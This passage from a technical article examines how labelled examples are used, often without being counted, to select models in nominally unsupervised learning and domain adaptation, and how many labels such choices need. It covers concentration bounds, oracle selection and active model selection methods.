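# Choosing Models with a Few Labels in Unsupervised Learning and Domain Adaptation

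## Where labels enter methods that are said to need none

Machine learning fits a mathematical model to examples so that the model can make predictions about new cases. In classification, each example belongs to one of several classes, and a label, usually supplied by a person, records the right class. Labeling takes time. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) mentions a collection of street photographs in which marking up one image took about an hour and a half. Researchers have therefore built many methods that learn from examples with few labels or none.

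Someone using these methods still has to decide when to stop training, which settings to use and which of several finished models to keep. A *candidate* is one of the finished models, probes (small classifiers that read a larger model's internal state) or labellings to choose from. *Selection labels* are labelled examples used only to choose among candidates, not to train them. *Hidden labelled selection* is the use of selection labels in a method that is presented as needing no labels, or that leaves them out of its stated label budget. This matters for attempts to read true answers out of language models, because Collin Burns has argued that a few bits would pick out what a model believes from a short list of candidates, and a method that relies on this needs a source for those bits.

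### The learning settings

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, open with a convenient example. Someone has a model that recognises animals in photographs and now needs it to work on drawings. The photographs come with species names and the drawings do not. The main learning settings differ in what the learner receives:

| Setting | What the learner receives | What it must classify |
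|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Photos with names | New photos |
| Unsupervised | Drawings without names | Drawings, sorted into groups |
| Semi-supervised | A few drawings with names, many without | Drawings |
| Weakly supervised | Drawings with cheap, unreliable labels, such as words in a file name | Drawings |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Photos with names, drawings without | Drawings |

In domain adaptation, the photographs are the *source domain*, the labeled data, and the drawings are the *target domain*, the differently distributed data on which the model must work. The word "unsupervised" describes only the target data, so a method called unsupervised can train on any number of photo labels. Wilson and Cook point out that authors have used such terms in conflicting ways.

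A common recipe minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{adapt}}$$

The classification part $L_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong answers on the photographs. The adaptation part $L_{\text{adapt}}$ penalises, for instance, differences between how the network represents photographs and how it represents drawings. Computing these differences doesn't require knowing what the drawings show. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the adaptation part counts.

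### Parameters, hyperparameters and the three sets of data

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, step by step, to reduce the loss. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not change, such as the weight $\lambda$, the size of each step, and the number of steps.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) describes the usual routine for setting hyperparameters in supervised learning. The researcher divides the labelled data into training, validation and test sets, and uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters. At intervals, the researcher saves a *checkpoint*, the state of the model at that moment, and measures its accuracy on the validation set. The run ends when accuracy stops rising, and its best checkpoint represents that choice of hyperparameters. The researcher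 repeats the process with other values and keeps the best checkpoint from all the runs as the final model. The validation labels are therefore openly used as selection labels. The test set is held back until the end because the highest of many validation accuracies is partly due to luck and overstates how well the chosen model will do on fresh data.

The routine fails on the drawings, since a validation set of drawings has no labels to compute accuracy from. Labelled photographs are available, but accuracy on them can favour the wrong settings. For example, *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018), on telling favourable from unfavourable texts across subject areas, used a method with two weights on terms that involved unlabelled target data. Its authors expected that tuning on source labels would set both weights to zero, because target data do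 nothing for accuracy on the source. They instead tuned the weights on target labels for one pair of domains and reused the values on the others. In the animal example, accuracy on photographs would likewise tend to favour $\lambda = 0$, which means no adaptation.

Domain adaptation papers usually report accuracy on the same target images used for adaptation. Musgrave and colleagues instead split both domains, adapted their models on one part of the target images and tested them on the other. Among the methods that beat an unadapted model, average accuracy was lower on the unseen images than on those used for adaptation, by 1.5 points on Office31, a small benchmark, and by 0.2 points on the larger OfficeHome. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) splits the target data three ways, with separate images for adapting, choosing and testing models.

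They also write the whole procedure as two nested problems:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; d(f_{\theta_h}, D_V), \qquad \theta_h = \arg\min_\theta \; L(f_\theta, D_S, D_T; h)$$

The formula on the right describes training, which finds the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss on labelled photographs $D_S$ and unlabelled drawings $D_T$ for given hyperparameters $h$. The formula on the left describes selection, which keeps the trained model with the best score $d$ on validation data $D_V$. An author who calls a method unsupervised usually has training in mind. If $d$ is accuracy on labelled drawings, the method still uses target labels during selection.

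How much this matters depends on how much of the model the left-hand formula determines, and parameters can be moved from one formula to the other. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) note that any parameter can be regarded as a hyperparameter. Someone who moved every parameter into $h$ and searched for the best accuracy on labelled drawings would in fact be doing supervised learning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and they therefore regard an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters as incomplete.

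### The points of entry

Researchers can use selection labels to decide when to stop training, which hyperparameters and algorithm to use, which layer or prompt to read from, and whether to invert the answer.

Stopping time is the easiest to overlook, because people rarely think of it as a choice between models. Accuracy on the drawings may rise and then fall during training, and a researcher who measures it with the labels and reports the peak has used those labels to choose a model. The benchmark *RLSbench* (2023) reports results of this sort separately, in its appendices. *Parameter Reference Loss for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jin, Calland and colleagues, 2017) proposes fixing the length of training in advance and always keeping the last snapshot. This keeps labels out of the choice of stopping time, but it requires methods whose accuracy does not collapse late in training.

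Labels are harder to avoid when choosing hyperparameters. Jin and colleagues considered adaptation methods generally more sensitive to hyperparameters than supervised ones, so fixing them blindly can hurt performance. Wilson and Cook found researchers tuning on anything from one labelled target example per class to the entire labelled target set. Some disclosed this openly. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) reported finding no universally applicable way to tune without target labels, and used a small labelled target set for every method it compared. In clustering, which sorts unlabelled examples into groups, the number of groups is a similar hyperparameter, and *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) lists two earlier methods that take the true number as an input.

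Choosing among algorithms multiplies the number of candidate models. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, identify each candidate by its algorithm, hyperparameters and training iteration. Nine algorithms, three values of $\lambda$ and 50 checkpoints per run give 1,350 candidates for each task. Labels can also shape an algorithm before any user sees it. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, suspect that researchers watched validation accuracy while designing the more elaborate methods for learning from a handful of examples, even where a paper reports no tuning. Such use is the hardest to count because it leaves no labelled file.

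Researchers working with language models also choose the prompt, which is the wording that gives the model its task, and the layer of the network that a probe reads from. Either choice can change accuracy a good deal. Neither has to involve labels, since a researcher can average over all prompts or settle on the last layer before looking at any results. But trying every layer and reporting the most accurate one is selection with labels, because measuring accuracy requires them.

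Orientation is deciding which side of a two-way split found without labels means "true" and which "false", or, among the drawings, which group is the cats and which the dogs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with contrast-consistent search (CCS). This unsupervised method searches a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite, confident answers. If the probabilities for the statement and its negation add up to one, swapping "true" and "false" throughout does not change the loss. For their evaluation, the researchers scored both readings against the test labels and kept the better one, and they described in an appendix how one could in principle choose the orientation without labels. They already chose among ten training runs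 without labels, by keeping the one with the lowest unsupervised loss.

The number of ways to match names to groups grows quickly with the number of groups. Ten species names can be matched one-to-one with ten groups of drawings in 3,628,800 ways, and the usual measure of clustering accuracy uses the match that best fits the true labels.

### Oracle selection and selection gain

In the running example, a researcher trains one adaptation algorithm on labeled photographs and unlabeled drawings, with three values of $\lambda$, and saves 50 checkpoints from each run. The researcher then labels 200 drawings by hand to measure accuracy, scores all 150 checkpoints on them and publishes the highest accuracy under the heading "unsupervised". Although training used no drawing labels, the researcher used 200 to choose which model to publish.

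*Oracle selection* means choosing the candidate that scores best on the true target labels, which a real user would not have. Musgrave and colleagues found it in most of the published code they inspected, and accept it in research as a way to find the upper bound of an algorithm's accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited their oracle to 20 checks against the target labels per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting, and only at the final checkpoint. Using the labels to choose the stopping time as well gives many more chances of a high score by luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask researchers to identify oracle results and never to compare them with results obtained without an oracle. Such comparisons still appear, though they do not always favor the new method. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025), in one comparison, compares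 its own model, chosen without target labels, with rival methods' best results by target accuracy.

*Selection gain* measures how much a choice contributed. It is the accuracy of the chosen candidate minus the average accuracy of a random pick from the same set. Suppose five checkpoints of the animal model classify 58, 61, 64, 66 and 71 per cent of the drawings correctly. Their average is 64, so oracle selection, which takes the checkpoint at 71, has a gain of 7 points. A *label-free score* is a number computed without target labels and used in place of target accuracy to rank candidates. Selecting by such a score might lead to the checkpoint at 66, for a gain of 2 points. Selecting by accuracy on photographs might lead to the one at 61, for a gain of minus 3.

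Perez and colleagues found losses of this kind when they compared ways of choosing a prompt for nine language models on factual questions, with about a dozen candidate prompts for each type of fact. Choosing with only the five examples that the model also learned from closed 20 to 40 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the average prompt and the best one, which left accuracy 5 to 7 points below the best. About a quarter of the time, the chosen prompt was about 13 per cent worse than the average.

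Selection gain measures the effect of a choice, not how much information went into it. The extreme case is orientation, the choice of which side of a two-way split gets which label. If one assignment is right 71 per cent of the time, the reverse is right 29 per cent of the time, and picking between them at random averages 50 per cent. Choosing the better one gives a selection gain of 21 points, so a single binary choice accounts for everything the method achieves above chance. But that choice would have gained nothing if the unsupervised method had not found a split that tracks the true labels.

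### Whether a good candidate exists, and whether a user could find it

An oracle result shows whether the pool contains a good candidate, but readers often misread it as showing whether someone could have found that candidate without target labels.

Knowing that a pool contains a good candidate is informative when the pool is small or when most of its members are good. Otherwise, it can be of little use. For example, a hundred drawings of cats and dogs have $2^{100}$ possible labellings. A pool of all of them contains the perfect one, but picking it out takes all hundred labels.

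Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, compared oracle selection with label-free selection on eleven medical tasks, such as moving a diagnostic model from one hospital's scans to another's. With oracle selection over all algorithms, accuracy averaged 84.5 per cent, and the selected model beat one trained on the source alone on every task. With the best of 13 label-free scores, accuracy averaged 78.2 per cent. They call the shortfall from the oracle the selection gap, and selection gain is the improvement over a random pick. The two add up to the oracle's own selection gain, so a choice can leave a large gap and still be much better than chance.

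Some of the gap is probably due to chance. On one of the brain-scan tasks, the oracle's model reached 93.2 per cent, more than the 90.9 of a model trained on labelled target scans. The oracle had picked the highest of 1,350 results, each measured on roughly a hundred scans, where chance alone moves a result by about three points. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, since the gap was widest, at 10.6 points, on a much larger collection of 5,856 chest X-rays. The figure of 78.2 also overstates how well the label-free scores work, because Xiong and colleagues used target labels to find the best of the 13 for each task. A hospital without labels would have to pick one score in advance, and no single score was reliable across the eleven tasks.

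## How many labels it takes to choose among candidates

The brain-scan task used about a hundred labelled scans to choose among 1,350 candidates. Whether a hundred labels are enough depends on what they are used for. Measuring one model's accuracy to within a percentage point can take thousands of labels, while choosing between two models that often give different answers may take a dozen or so.

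### From one error rate to many candidates

Take one finished model and $n$ labelled examples, picked at random from the target domain, and count the share that the model gets wrong. This measured error rate will differ somewhat from the true rate over the whole target domain, depending on which examples came up. Hoeffding's inequality, published by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1963, limits the chance of a large difference:

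$$P(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. Call the acceptable chance of failure $\delta$, set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an estimate of the error rate within one point at 95 per cent confidence ($\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$), the inequality gives 18,444 labels. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) put this at nearly 20,000 in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, and found it disheartening because the methods they compared often differed by a point or less. The figure is pessimistic because the inequality has to hold for any error rate. For a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,800.

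Now score $K$ candidates on the same examples. The chance that at least one of the measured rates is off by $\varepsilon$ or more cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, $2K\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. Solving as before gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the approximate numbers of labels are:

| Candidates | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 1 point |
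|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 740 | 18,400 |
| 8 | 290 | 1,150 | 28,800 |
| 150 | 435 | 1,740 | 43,500 |
| 1,024 | 530 | 2,120 | 53,100 |

The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. The *deciding bits* are the information needed to name one candidate, which is $\log_2 K$ for $K$ equally likely candidates, so 8 candidates take 3 bits and 1,024 take 10. Doubling the number of candidates adds one bit and requires $\ln 2 / (2\varepsilon^2)$ more labels, or about 35 at a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of ten percentage points. The tolerance has a larger effect, because halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of labels.

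The table's guarantee is for measuring candidates, and the guarantee for choosing one is weaker. If every measurement is within ten points of the truth, a candidate with a true accuracy of 70 per cent can score 80, and so can one with a true accuracy of 90. The candidate with the highest score can therefore be up to 20 points less accurate than the best one. To guarantee a choice within ten points of the best, the measurements must be within five points ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), which takes 1,150 labels for eight candidates.

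The bound also assumes that the list of candidates exists before anyone looks at the labels. Suppose a researcher tries ten planned changes one after another, keeping or dropping each according to the score on the same labelled set. The researcher trains only eleven models but could have ended up with any of 1,024, so $K$ must be 1,024.

In the animal example, a researcher scored 150 checkpoints on 200 labelled drawings. Solving the formula for $\varepsilon$ gives about 0.15, so the published checkpoint could in principle be $2\varepsilon$, or about 30 percentage points, worse than the best one in the pool. The actual gap is usually much smaller, partly because neighbouring checkpoints give nearly the same answers.

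### Only disagreements separate candidates

A label helps choose between two candidates only when they give different answers for that input, because when they give the same answer, the label raises or lowers both scores together.

Suppose two models sort drawings into cats and dogs with accuracies of 90 and 86 per cent, and disagree on 10 per cent of drawings. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Only the better model is right on 7 per cent of all drawings, and only the worse model is right on 3 per cent, since these shares add up to 10 and differ by 4. The better model is therefore right in 70 per cent of disagreements. If the researcher labels 15 drawings on which the models disagree and keeps the model that is right more often, the chance of keeping the worse one is 5 per cent. Finding 15 such drawings by labelling at random takes about 150 labels, because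 the models disagree on only one drawing in ten.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the same choice would take about 5,500 labels, because separating models four points apart means measuring each to within two points. Fewer labels are enough if we measure only the difference between the models and know that they mostly agree.

The saving shrinks quickly as the models get closer in accuracy. For a fixed risk, the number of random labels grows roughly in proportion to the rate of disagreement divided by the square of the accuracy gap. If the accuracies were 90 and 89 per cent, with disagreement still at 10 per cent, the better model would be right in only 55 per cent of disagreements. Choosing between them would take about 270 informative labels, or 2,700 random ones. Oliver and colleagues worked with gaps of about this size, and in their experiments small validation sets could not reliably separate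 the methods, even when they compared differences on the same examples. With more than two classes, some disagreements are also uninformative, because both models can be wrong in different ways and labelling such an input does not help choose between them.

### Choosing a side and naming groups

The easiest choice is between the two orientations of a split, which CCS leaves open. The orientations give opposite answers on every input, so every label helps to choose between them, and their accuracies are usually far apart. If the better orientation is 80 per cent accurate, choosing by one random label gives the wrong one 20 per cent of the time, and choosing by a majority of nine labels does so about 2 per cent of the time.

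Orienting a split takes more labels when the split is less accurate. At 60 per cent accuracy, nine labels give the wrong orientation 27 per cent of the time, and reducing this risk to 5 per cent takes about 65 labels.

With more than two groups, the labels have to match each group with a class. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, compare this to the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random packets until they have every coupon in a set. If the groups are pure and equally large, it takes on average about 29 randomly chosen drawings to see each of ten species, and about 519 to see each of a hundred. The number grows like $K \log K$, where $K$ is now the number of groups. Dan and colleagues prove that on the order of $K \log K$ labels are also enough when the groups overlap and do not match the classes exactly, provided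 that the right class is the most common one in each group.

Their guarantee shows how the number of labels needed grows, but it is too loose for planning how many to collect. For two equally large groups that are 80 per cent pure, with a 2 per cent risk of failure allowed, their formula for majority voting gives about 470 labels, while the direct calculation above gives nine.

### When labels do nothing but name

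The theory of learning mostly from unlabelled data, with only a few labels, goes back to Castelli and Cover in the 1990s. Dan and colleagues explain that the 1995 version assumes that there are two classes, that each class corresponds exactly to one component of the data's distribution, and that the learner already knows this distribution completely, so it needs labels only to tell which component is which class. The 1996 follow-up still assumes that the learner knows the shape of each class's distribution, but the learner has to estimate how common each class is.

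Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate the later result. With $n_u$ unlabelled and $n_l$ labelled examples, the error above that of the best possible classifier is

$$O(1/n_u) + \exp(-D\,n_l + o(n_l)), \qquad D = -\ln\left\{2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\int\sqrt{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}\,dx\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of one class, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the distributions of examples in each class. The integral measures their overlap, and less overlap makes $D$ larger. The first term shrinks slowly with more unlabelled data, while the second, which comes from naming the classes, shrinks exponentially with the number of labels. In this sense a labelled example is exponentially more valuable than an unlabelled one.

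If two equally common classes follow spherical normal distributions with unit variance and centres $2s$ apart, the integral is $\exp(-s^2/2)$, so $D = s^2/2$. At $s = 1$, the best possible classifier is 84 per cent accurate, each label multiplies the naming term by about 0.61, and ten labels bring that term below 1 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption that the classes are the components. If the clearest split among the drawings is between pencil and ink, labels can show which side has more cats, but they can't make the split separate cats from dogs. Sinha and Belkin studied milder mismatches, in which the true classes are slightly distorted versions of the assumed ones. The excess error then falls exponentially as labels are added, but only until it is about as large as the distortion. Reducing it further requires using labels to redraw the boundary, and the excess error then falls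 only like $1/\sqrt{n_l}$. Adding unlabelled data also stops helping beyond a certain amount.

Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, asked whether a learner that uses labels only for naming is giving something up. They call such a learner UL+, for unsupervised learning plus a label-based choice of sign. It finds the boundary between the classes from unlabelled data alone, then uses the labelled examples to decide which side is which. Their analysis covers the same pair of round, equally large clouds, now with unknown centres at a distance $s$ on either side of the origin and with $m$ numbers describing each example. Given enough unlabelled data, the expected excess error of their UL+ learner is at most of the order of

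$$\exp(-s^2/2)\,\frac{m}{s^3 n_u} + \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,n_l\, s^2 (1-c)^2\right)$$

where $c$ is a correction that vanishes as the unlabelled data grow. The second term is the risk of naming the sides wrongly, and its exponent approaches the $D n_l$ of Castelli and Cover. With $s = 1$, $m = 10$ and a million unlabelled examples, the two terms are equal at about 24 labels, ignoring constants. From then on, further labels hardly help, since only unlabelled data reduce the first term.

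A supervised learner that ignores the unlabelled data has an excess error of the order of $\exp(-s^2/2)\,m/(s\,n_l)$. If we compare the two rates and again ignore constants, supervised training is better once $n_l$ exceeds $s^2 n_u$. With 7,000 unlabelled examples and $s = 0.5$, using labels only for naming is better below 1,750 labels, and supervised training is better above that.

Țifrea and colleagues proved that no method can beat both rates by more than a constant factor on data of this kind. Switching between UL+ and supervised learning, depending on the amounts of data and the distance between the clouds, therefore achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. They still call UL+ "wasteful" because it never uses labels to refine the boundary, and constant factors can matter in practice. In their experiments, a weighted average of the two classifiers had a lower error than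 either alone, both on artificial data with 20 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled examples and on real data. They set the weight without using labels. The gains were largest when neither the labelled nor the unlabelled data was clearly more informative.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a hundred candidates all answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and a researcher scores them on 25 labels. Each has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, but the best score among the hundred will average about 75 per cent. The chosen candidate will still average 50 per cent on new questions, so the selection gain is zero. With 200 labels, the best score would still average about 59 per cent. Real candidates tend to share mistakes, which makes the overestimate smaller.

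Chance can also change which candidate scores highest. Suppose one of the hundred candidates is replaced by one with a true accuracy of 70 per cent. On 25 labels it typically scores 17 or 18, while the best score among the 99 coin-tossing candidates is typically 18 or 19. The researcher picks the good candidate only about a third of the time, and the average true accuracy of the pick is about 56 per cent. With 200 labels, the good candidate nearly always scores highest.

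Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, call this over-fitting in model selection. A noisy score can lead to a bad choice even if it is right on average for every candidate, so they argue that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. They found the resulting loss of accuracy "surprisingly large", often about the size of the differences that papers report between learning algorithms. They point out that the problem arises whenever someone optimises a selection criterion over a finite sample. Label-free scores are therefore exposed to it as well.

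A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen candidate's accuracy, but it does not improve the choice, and it increases the number of labels needed.

### Deciding bits are not selection gain

Labels can contribute a lot even when they supply only a few bits. If a yes-or-no classifier is right 10 per cent of the time, swapping its answers makes it right 90 per cent of the time, a selection gain of 40 points for one deciding bit. Choosing among 1,024 checkpoints that all score between 70 and 71 per cent takes ten bits but gains at most one point.

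The number of bits is also a poor guide to the number of labels. Choosing among 1,024 candidates takes ten bits. Suppose one candidate is always right and each of the others is right on a random half of yes-or-no questions. Each label then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and after 15 labels there is a 3 per cent chance that any are left. If the candidates are all fairly good and differ in accuracy by a few points, the same choice can take hundreds or thousands of labels. Anyone who argues that a few bits would settle a choice must also assume that the candidates differ sharply on questions that someone can answer.

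### Choosing which examples to label

If only some inputs are informative, it makes sense to label those first. Active model selection does this by using the candidates' answers to decide which input to label next. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, 2012) studies an early version in which the learner has a fixed number of tests and chooses which model to try on a random example in each one. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known for every case. More recent methods get more from each label by using it to test all candidates at once.

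*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduces Model Selector, which tracks the probability that each candidate is the best one. At each step, it requests the label expected to most reduce uncertainty about which candidate is best. It then multiplies the probability of each candidate that predicted the label correctly by $(1-r)/r$, relative to those that did not, where $r$ is an assumed error rate for the best candidate. At $r = 0.1$ the factor is 9, and Okanovic and colleagues found that updates this large could make the method settle on a candidate too early, even when the best one was 90 per cent accurate. They set $r$ without true labels, by running the procedure on labels drawn from the candidates' own predictions.

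They tested the method on 18 collections with more than 1,500 models in all. In the most favourable case, it needed 94 per cent fewer labels than the strongest rival to find the best model every time. To find a model within one point of the best, it needed a median of about 43 per cent fewer labels across the collections. On one collection it needed as many labels as the strongest rival, and on three it needed 6 to 24 per cent more.

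*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduced CODA, which also learns from the candidates' agreement with one another. It adds up all the candidates' predictions for each input and treats the favoured class as a provisional label. Comparing each candidate's predictions with these labels gives a first estimate of its confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true class. CODA uses these tables to calculate how likely each candidate is to be the best, requests the most informative label, updates the tables and repeats. Across 26 tasks, it found a model within one point of the best more than half the time with fewer than 25 labels, and more than 80 per cent of the time with fewer than 100.

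Twelve of these tasks involve domain adaptation. Kay and colleagues trained ten unsupervised adaptation algorithms to transfer object recognition from one style of image to another, such as from paintings to photographs, and saved 20 checkpoints from each, giving 200 candidates per task. Averaged over the twelve tasks and the first 100 labels, the model that CODA chose was 1.0 point less accurate than the best candidate. With randomly chosen labels, the shortfall was 2.2 points, far below the Hoeffding bound of about 42 points for 200 candidates and 100 labels. A hundred randomly chosen target labels can therefore be enough to select a model nearly as accurate as the best candidate.

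CODA did worse than random labelling on some tasks. On CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, the models it chose over the first 100 labels averaged 22 points below the best one, compared with under 4 points for random labelling. Kay and colleagues attributed this to unequal class sizes combined with biased candidates. CODA overestimated how balanced the classes were, and by the seventieth label it had settled on a model that gave the same answer to every sentence. A similar problem arose on CivilComments, a collection of online comments to sort by toxicity, where the best model was 98 per cent accurate on the common class and 54 per cent on the rare one. Starting from the candidates' consensus reduces the number of labels needed when the consensus is roughly right, but can increase the number needed when the candidates share a bias.

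*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that write free text. Its method, Select-LLM, requests reference answers to the questions on which the most plausible candidates give the least similar responses. On 23 datasets, it needed between 14.9 and 81.8 per cent fewer labels than the strongest competing method to identify the best model every time. With fewer labels, it could still choose a much worse model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when Select-LLM had enough labels to find the best model in 70 per cent of runs, its choice in the worst 5 per cent of runs scored at least 14.4 per cent below the best model in relative terms. The corresponding figure for random labelling with the same number of labels was 2.4 per cent.

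These methods need all the questions in advance. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) handles prompts that arrive one at a time. The probability that its method requests a label rises with the disagreement among the candidates and with the uncertainty about which is best. On ten datasets with more than 130 models, it used up to 71.67 per cent fewer labels than rival strategies.

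Labels chosen to be informative give a distorted estimate of accuracy. In the cat-and-dog example, the better model is right on 90 per cent of all drawings but only 70 per cent of those where the two models disagree. Turrin and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to labels that the method was unlikely to request. Such corrections are noisy when there are few labels, so it is simpler to measure the chosen model on a small, separate random sample.

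A user also has to decide when to stop labelling. The researchers who developed these methods had all the labels, so they could count how many it took to reach the best model. A user can't tell when that has happened, and Durmazkeser and colleagues leave stopping rules to future work. Until such rules exist, a user has to choose the number of labels beforehand, and may not save as many as the experiments report.

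## Semi-supervised learning: validation sets larger than the training set

Papers on semi-supervised learning usually state how many labels a method learned from, such as 1,000 labelled images alongside some 65,000 unlabelled ones. This number often excludes the labels used to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints. One standard benchmark had 7,325 of these selection labels, about seven times the stated number.

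### How the methods learn from unlabelled data

Most of these methods add a term for unlabelled data to the usual loss, with a weight $\lambda$, much as domain adaptation does.

In *consistency regularisation*, this term penalises changes in a network's output when an image changes in ways that should not matter, such as a small shift or added noise. The Π-Model passes each image through the network twice, with different random changes, and penalises the difference between the two outputs. Mean Teacher compares the network's output with that of a second network, whose parameters are a running average of the first one's. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) searches for the tiny change to an image that alters the output most, and trains the network to give the same output despite that change.

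*Pseudo-labelling* uses a network's confident predictions on unlabelled images as labels for further training. FixMatch, a later method, combines this with consistency regularisation by using a confident prediction on a lightly altered image as the label for a heavily altered copy.

These methods have more hyperparameters than supervised training does. They include $\lambda$ and how quickly it rises during training, the averaging rate in Mean Teacher, the size of the perturbation in VAT and the confidence threshold in pseudo-labelling. Raising the threshold removes wrong pseudo-labels but also discards more images. In *DMT*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 4,000 labelled images and found that 12.9 per cent of its pseudo-labels were wrong. Getting the error below 3 per cent meant discarding 60 per cent of the pseudo-labelled images.

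### The same methods with equal tuning

To build a benchmark, researchers typically take a fully labelled dataset and hide most of the training labels, but keep the standard validation set fully labelled. SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, has 7,325 validation images, and the usual experiment keeps 1,000 training labels. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has 5,000 validation images and usually 4,000 training labels. Oliver and colleagues objected that anyone who really had that many labels would train on most of them.

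They also suspected that earlier papers had compared the new methods with poorly tuned baselines. They therefore rewrote the main methods in one shared implementation, with the same network for all. Each method got 1,000 tuning trials, and so did a baseline that learned from the labelled images alone. For this comparison they kept the large validation sets, as was common practice. The table gives error rates without and with unlabelled data:

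| Method and collection | Earlier report | Gain (points) | Re-run | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Π-Model, CIFAR-10 | 34.85% to 12.36% | 22.5 | 20.26% to 16.37% | 3.9 |
| Π-Model, SVHN | 19.30% to 4.80% | 14.5 | 12.83% to 7.19% | 5.6 |
| Mean Teacher, CIFAR-10 | 20.66% to 12.31% | 8.4 | 20.26% to 15.87% | 4.4 |
| Mean Teacher, SVHN | 12.32% to 3.95% | 8.4 | 12.83% to 5.65% | 7.2 |

The gain shrank in every row, most of all for the Π-Model on CIFAR-10. It fell by 19 points there, about 15 because the baseline improved and the other 4 because the result with unlabelled data got worse. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of the change, because the networks differed too. Oliver and colleagues used one with about half as many parameters as most earlier work, and they warn against comparing the old and new figures directly. Another early paper on the Π-Model had reported a gain of only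 2.3 points on CIFAR-10, from a much stronger baseline.

They then trained networks without unlabelled data. A larger network, trained on the 4,000 labelled images with strong measures against over-fitting, reached an error of 13.4 per cent, close to the 13.13 per cent of the best semi-supervised method on the standard network. Training the standard network first on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and then on the 4,000 labels gave 12.09 per cent, better than any of the semi-supervised methods, even though they did no tuning for it. The error rose only to 12.91 per cent when they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10. However, this approach relies on more than a million labels from elsewhere, and it did not give convincing results on SVHN, where the images are less like ImageNet's.

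### What a hundred validation labels can distinguish

Oliver and colleagues also tested validation sets of realistic size. They took the models each method had produced from 1,000 SVHN labels and scored them on ten random samples of the validation set at each of several sample sizes. With 1,000 validation labels, they could tell some of the methods apart. With 100, a tenth of the number used for training, the scores varied more between samples than between methods.

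Comparing models on the same images can take fewer labels, so Oliver and colleagues also measured each model's error relative to the Π-Model's. The ranges of relative error still overlapped by more than the methods differed. On the full test set, the methods' error rates ran from 5.35 to 7.62 per cent, or about five to eight mistakes on 100 images.

They concluded that methods that need heavy tuning may have limited use in practice, and that extensive tuning on so few labels "may be somewhat futile". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it compared finished models that were all fairly good. Picking the worst of them would have lost only 2.3 points. The experiment did not test whether 100 labels are enough to reject a badly chosen $\lambda$.

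### A reply from medical imaging

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification*, asked whether tuning is worthwhile when the validation set is never larger than the training set. They used four collections:

| Collection | Task | Training labels | Validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TissueMNIST | Eight kinds of kidney cell | 400 | 400 |
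| PathMNIST | Nine tissue types in colorectal cancer slides | 450 | 450 |
| TMED-2 | Four views of the heart in ultrasound | 1,660 | 235 |
| AIROGS | Signs of glaucoma in photographs of the retina | 600 | 600 |

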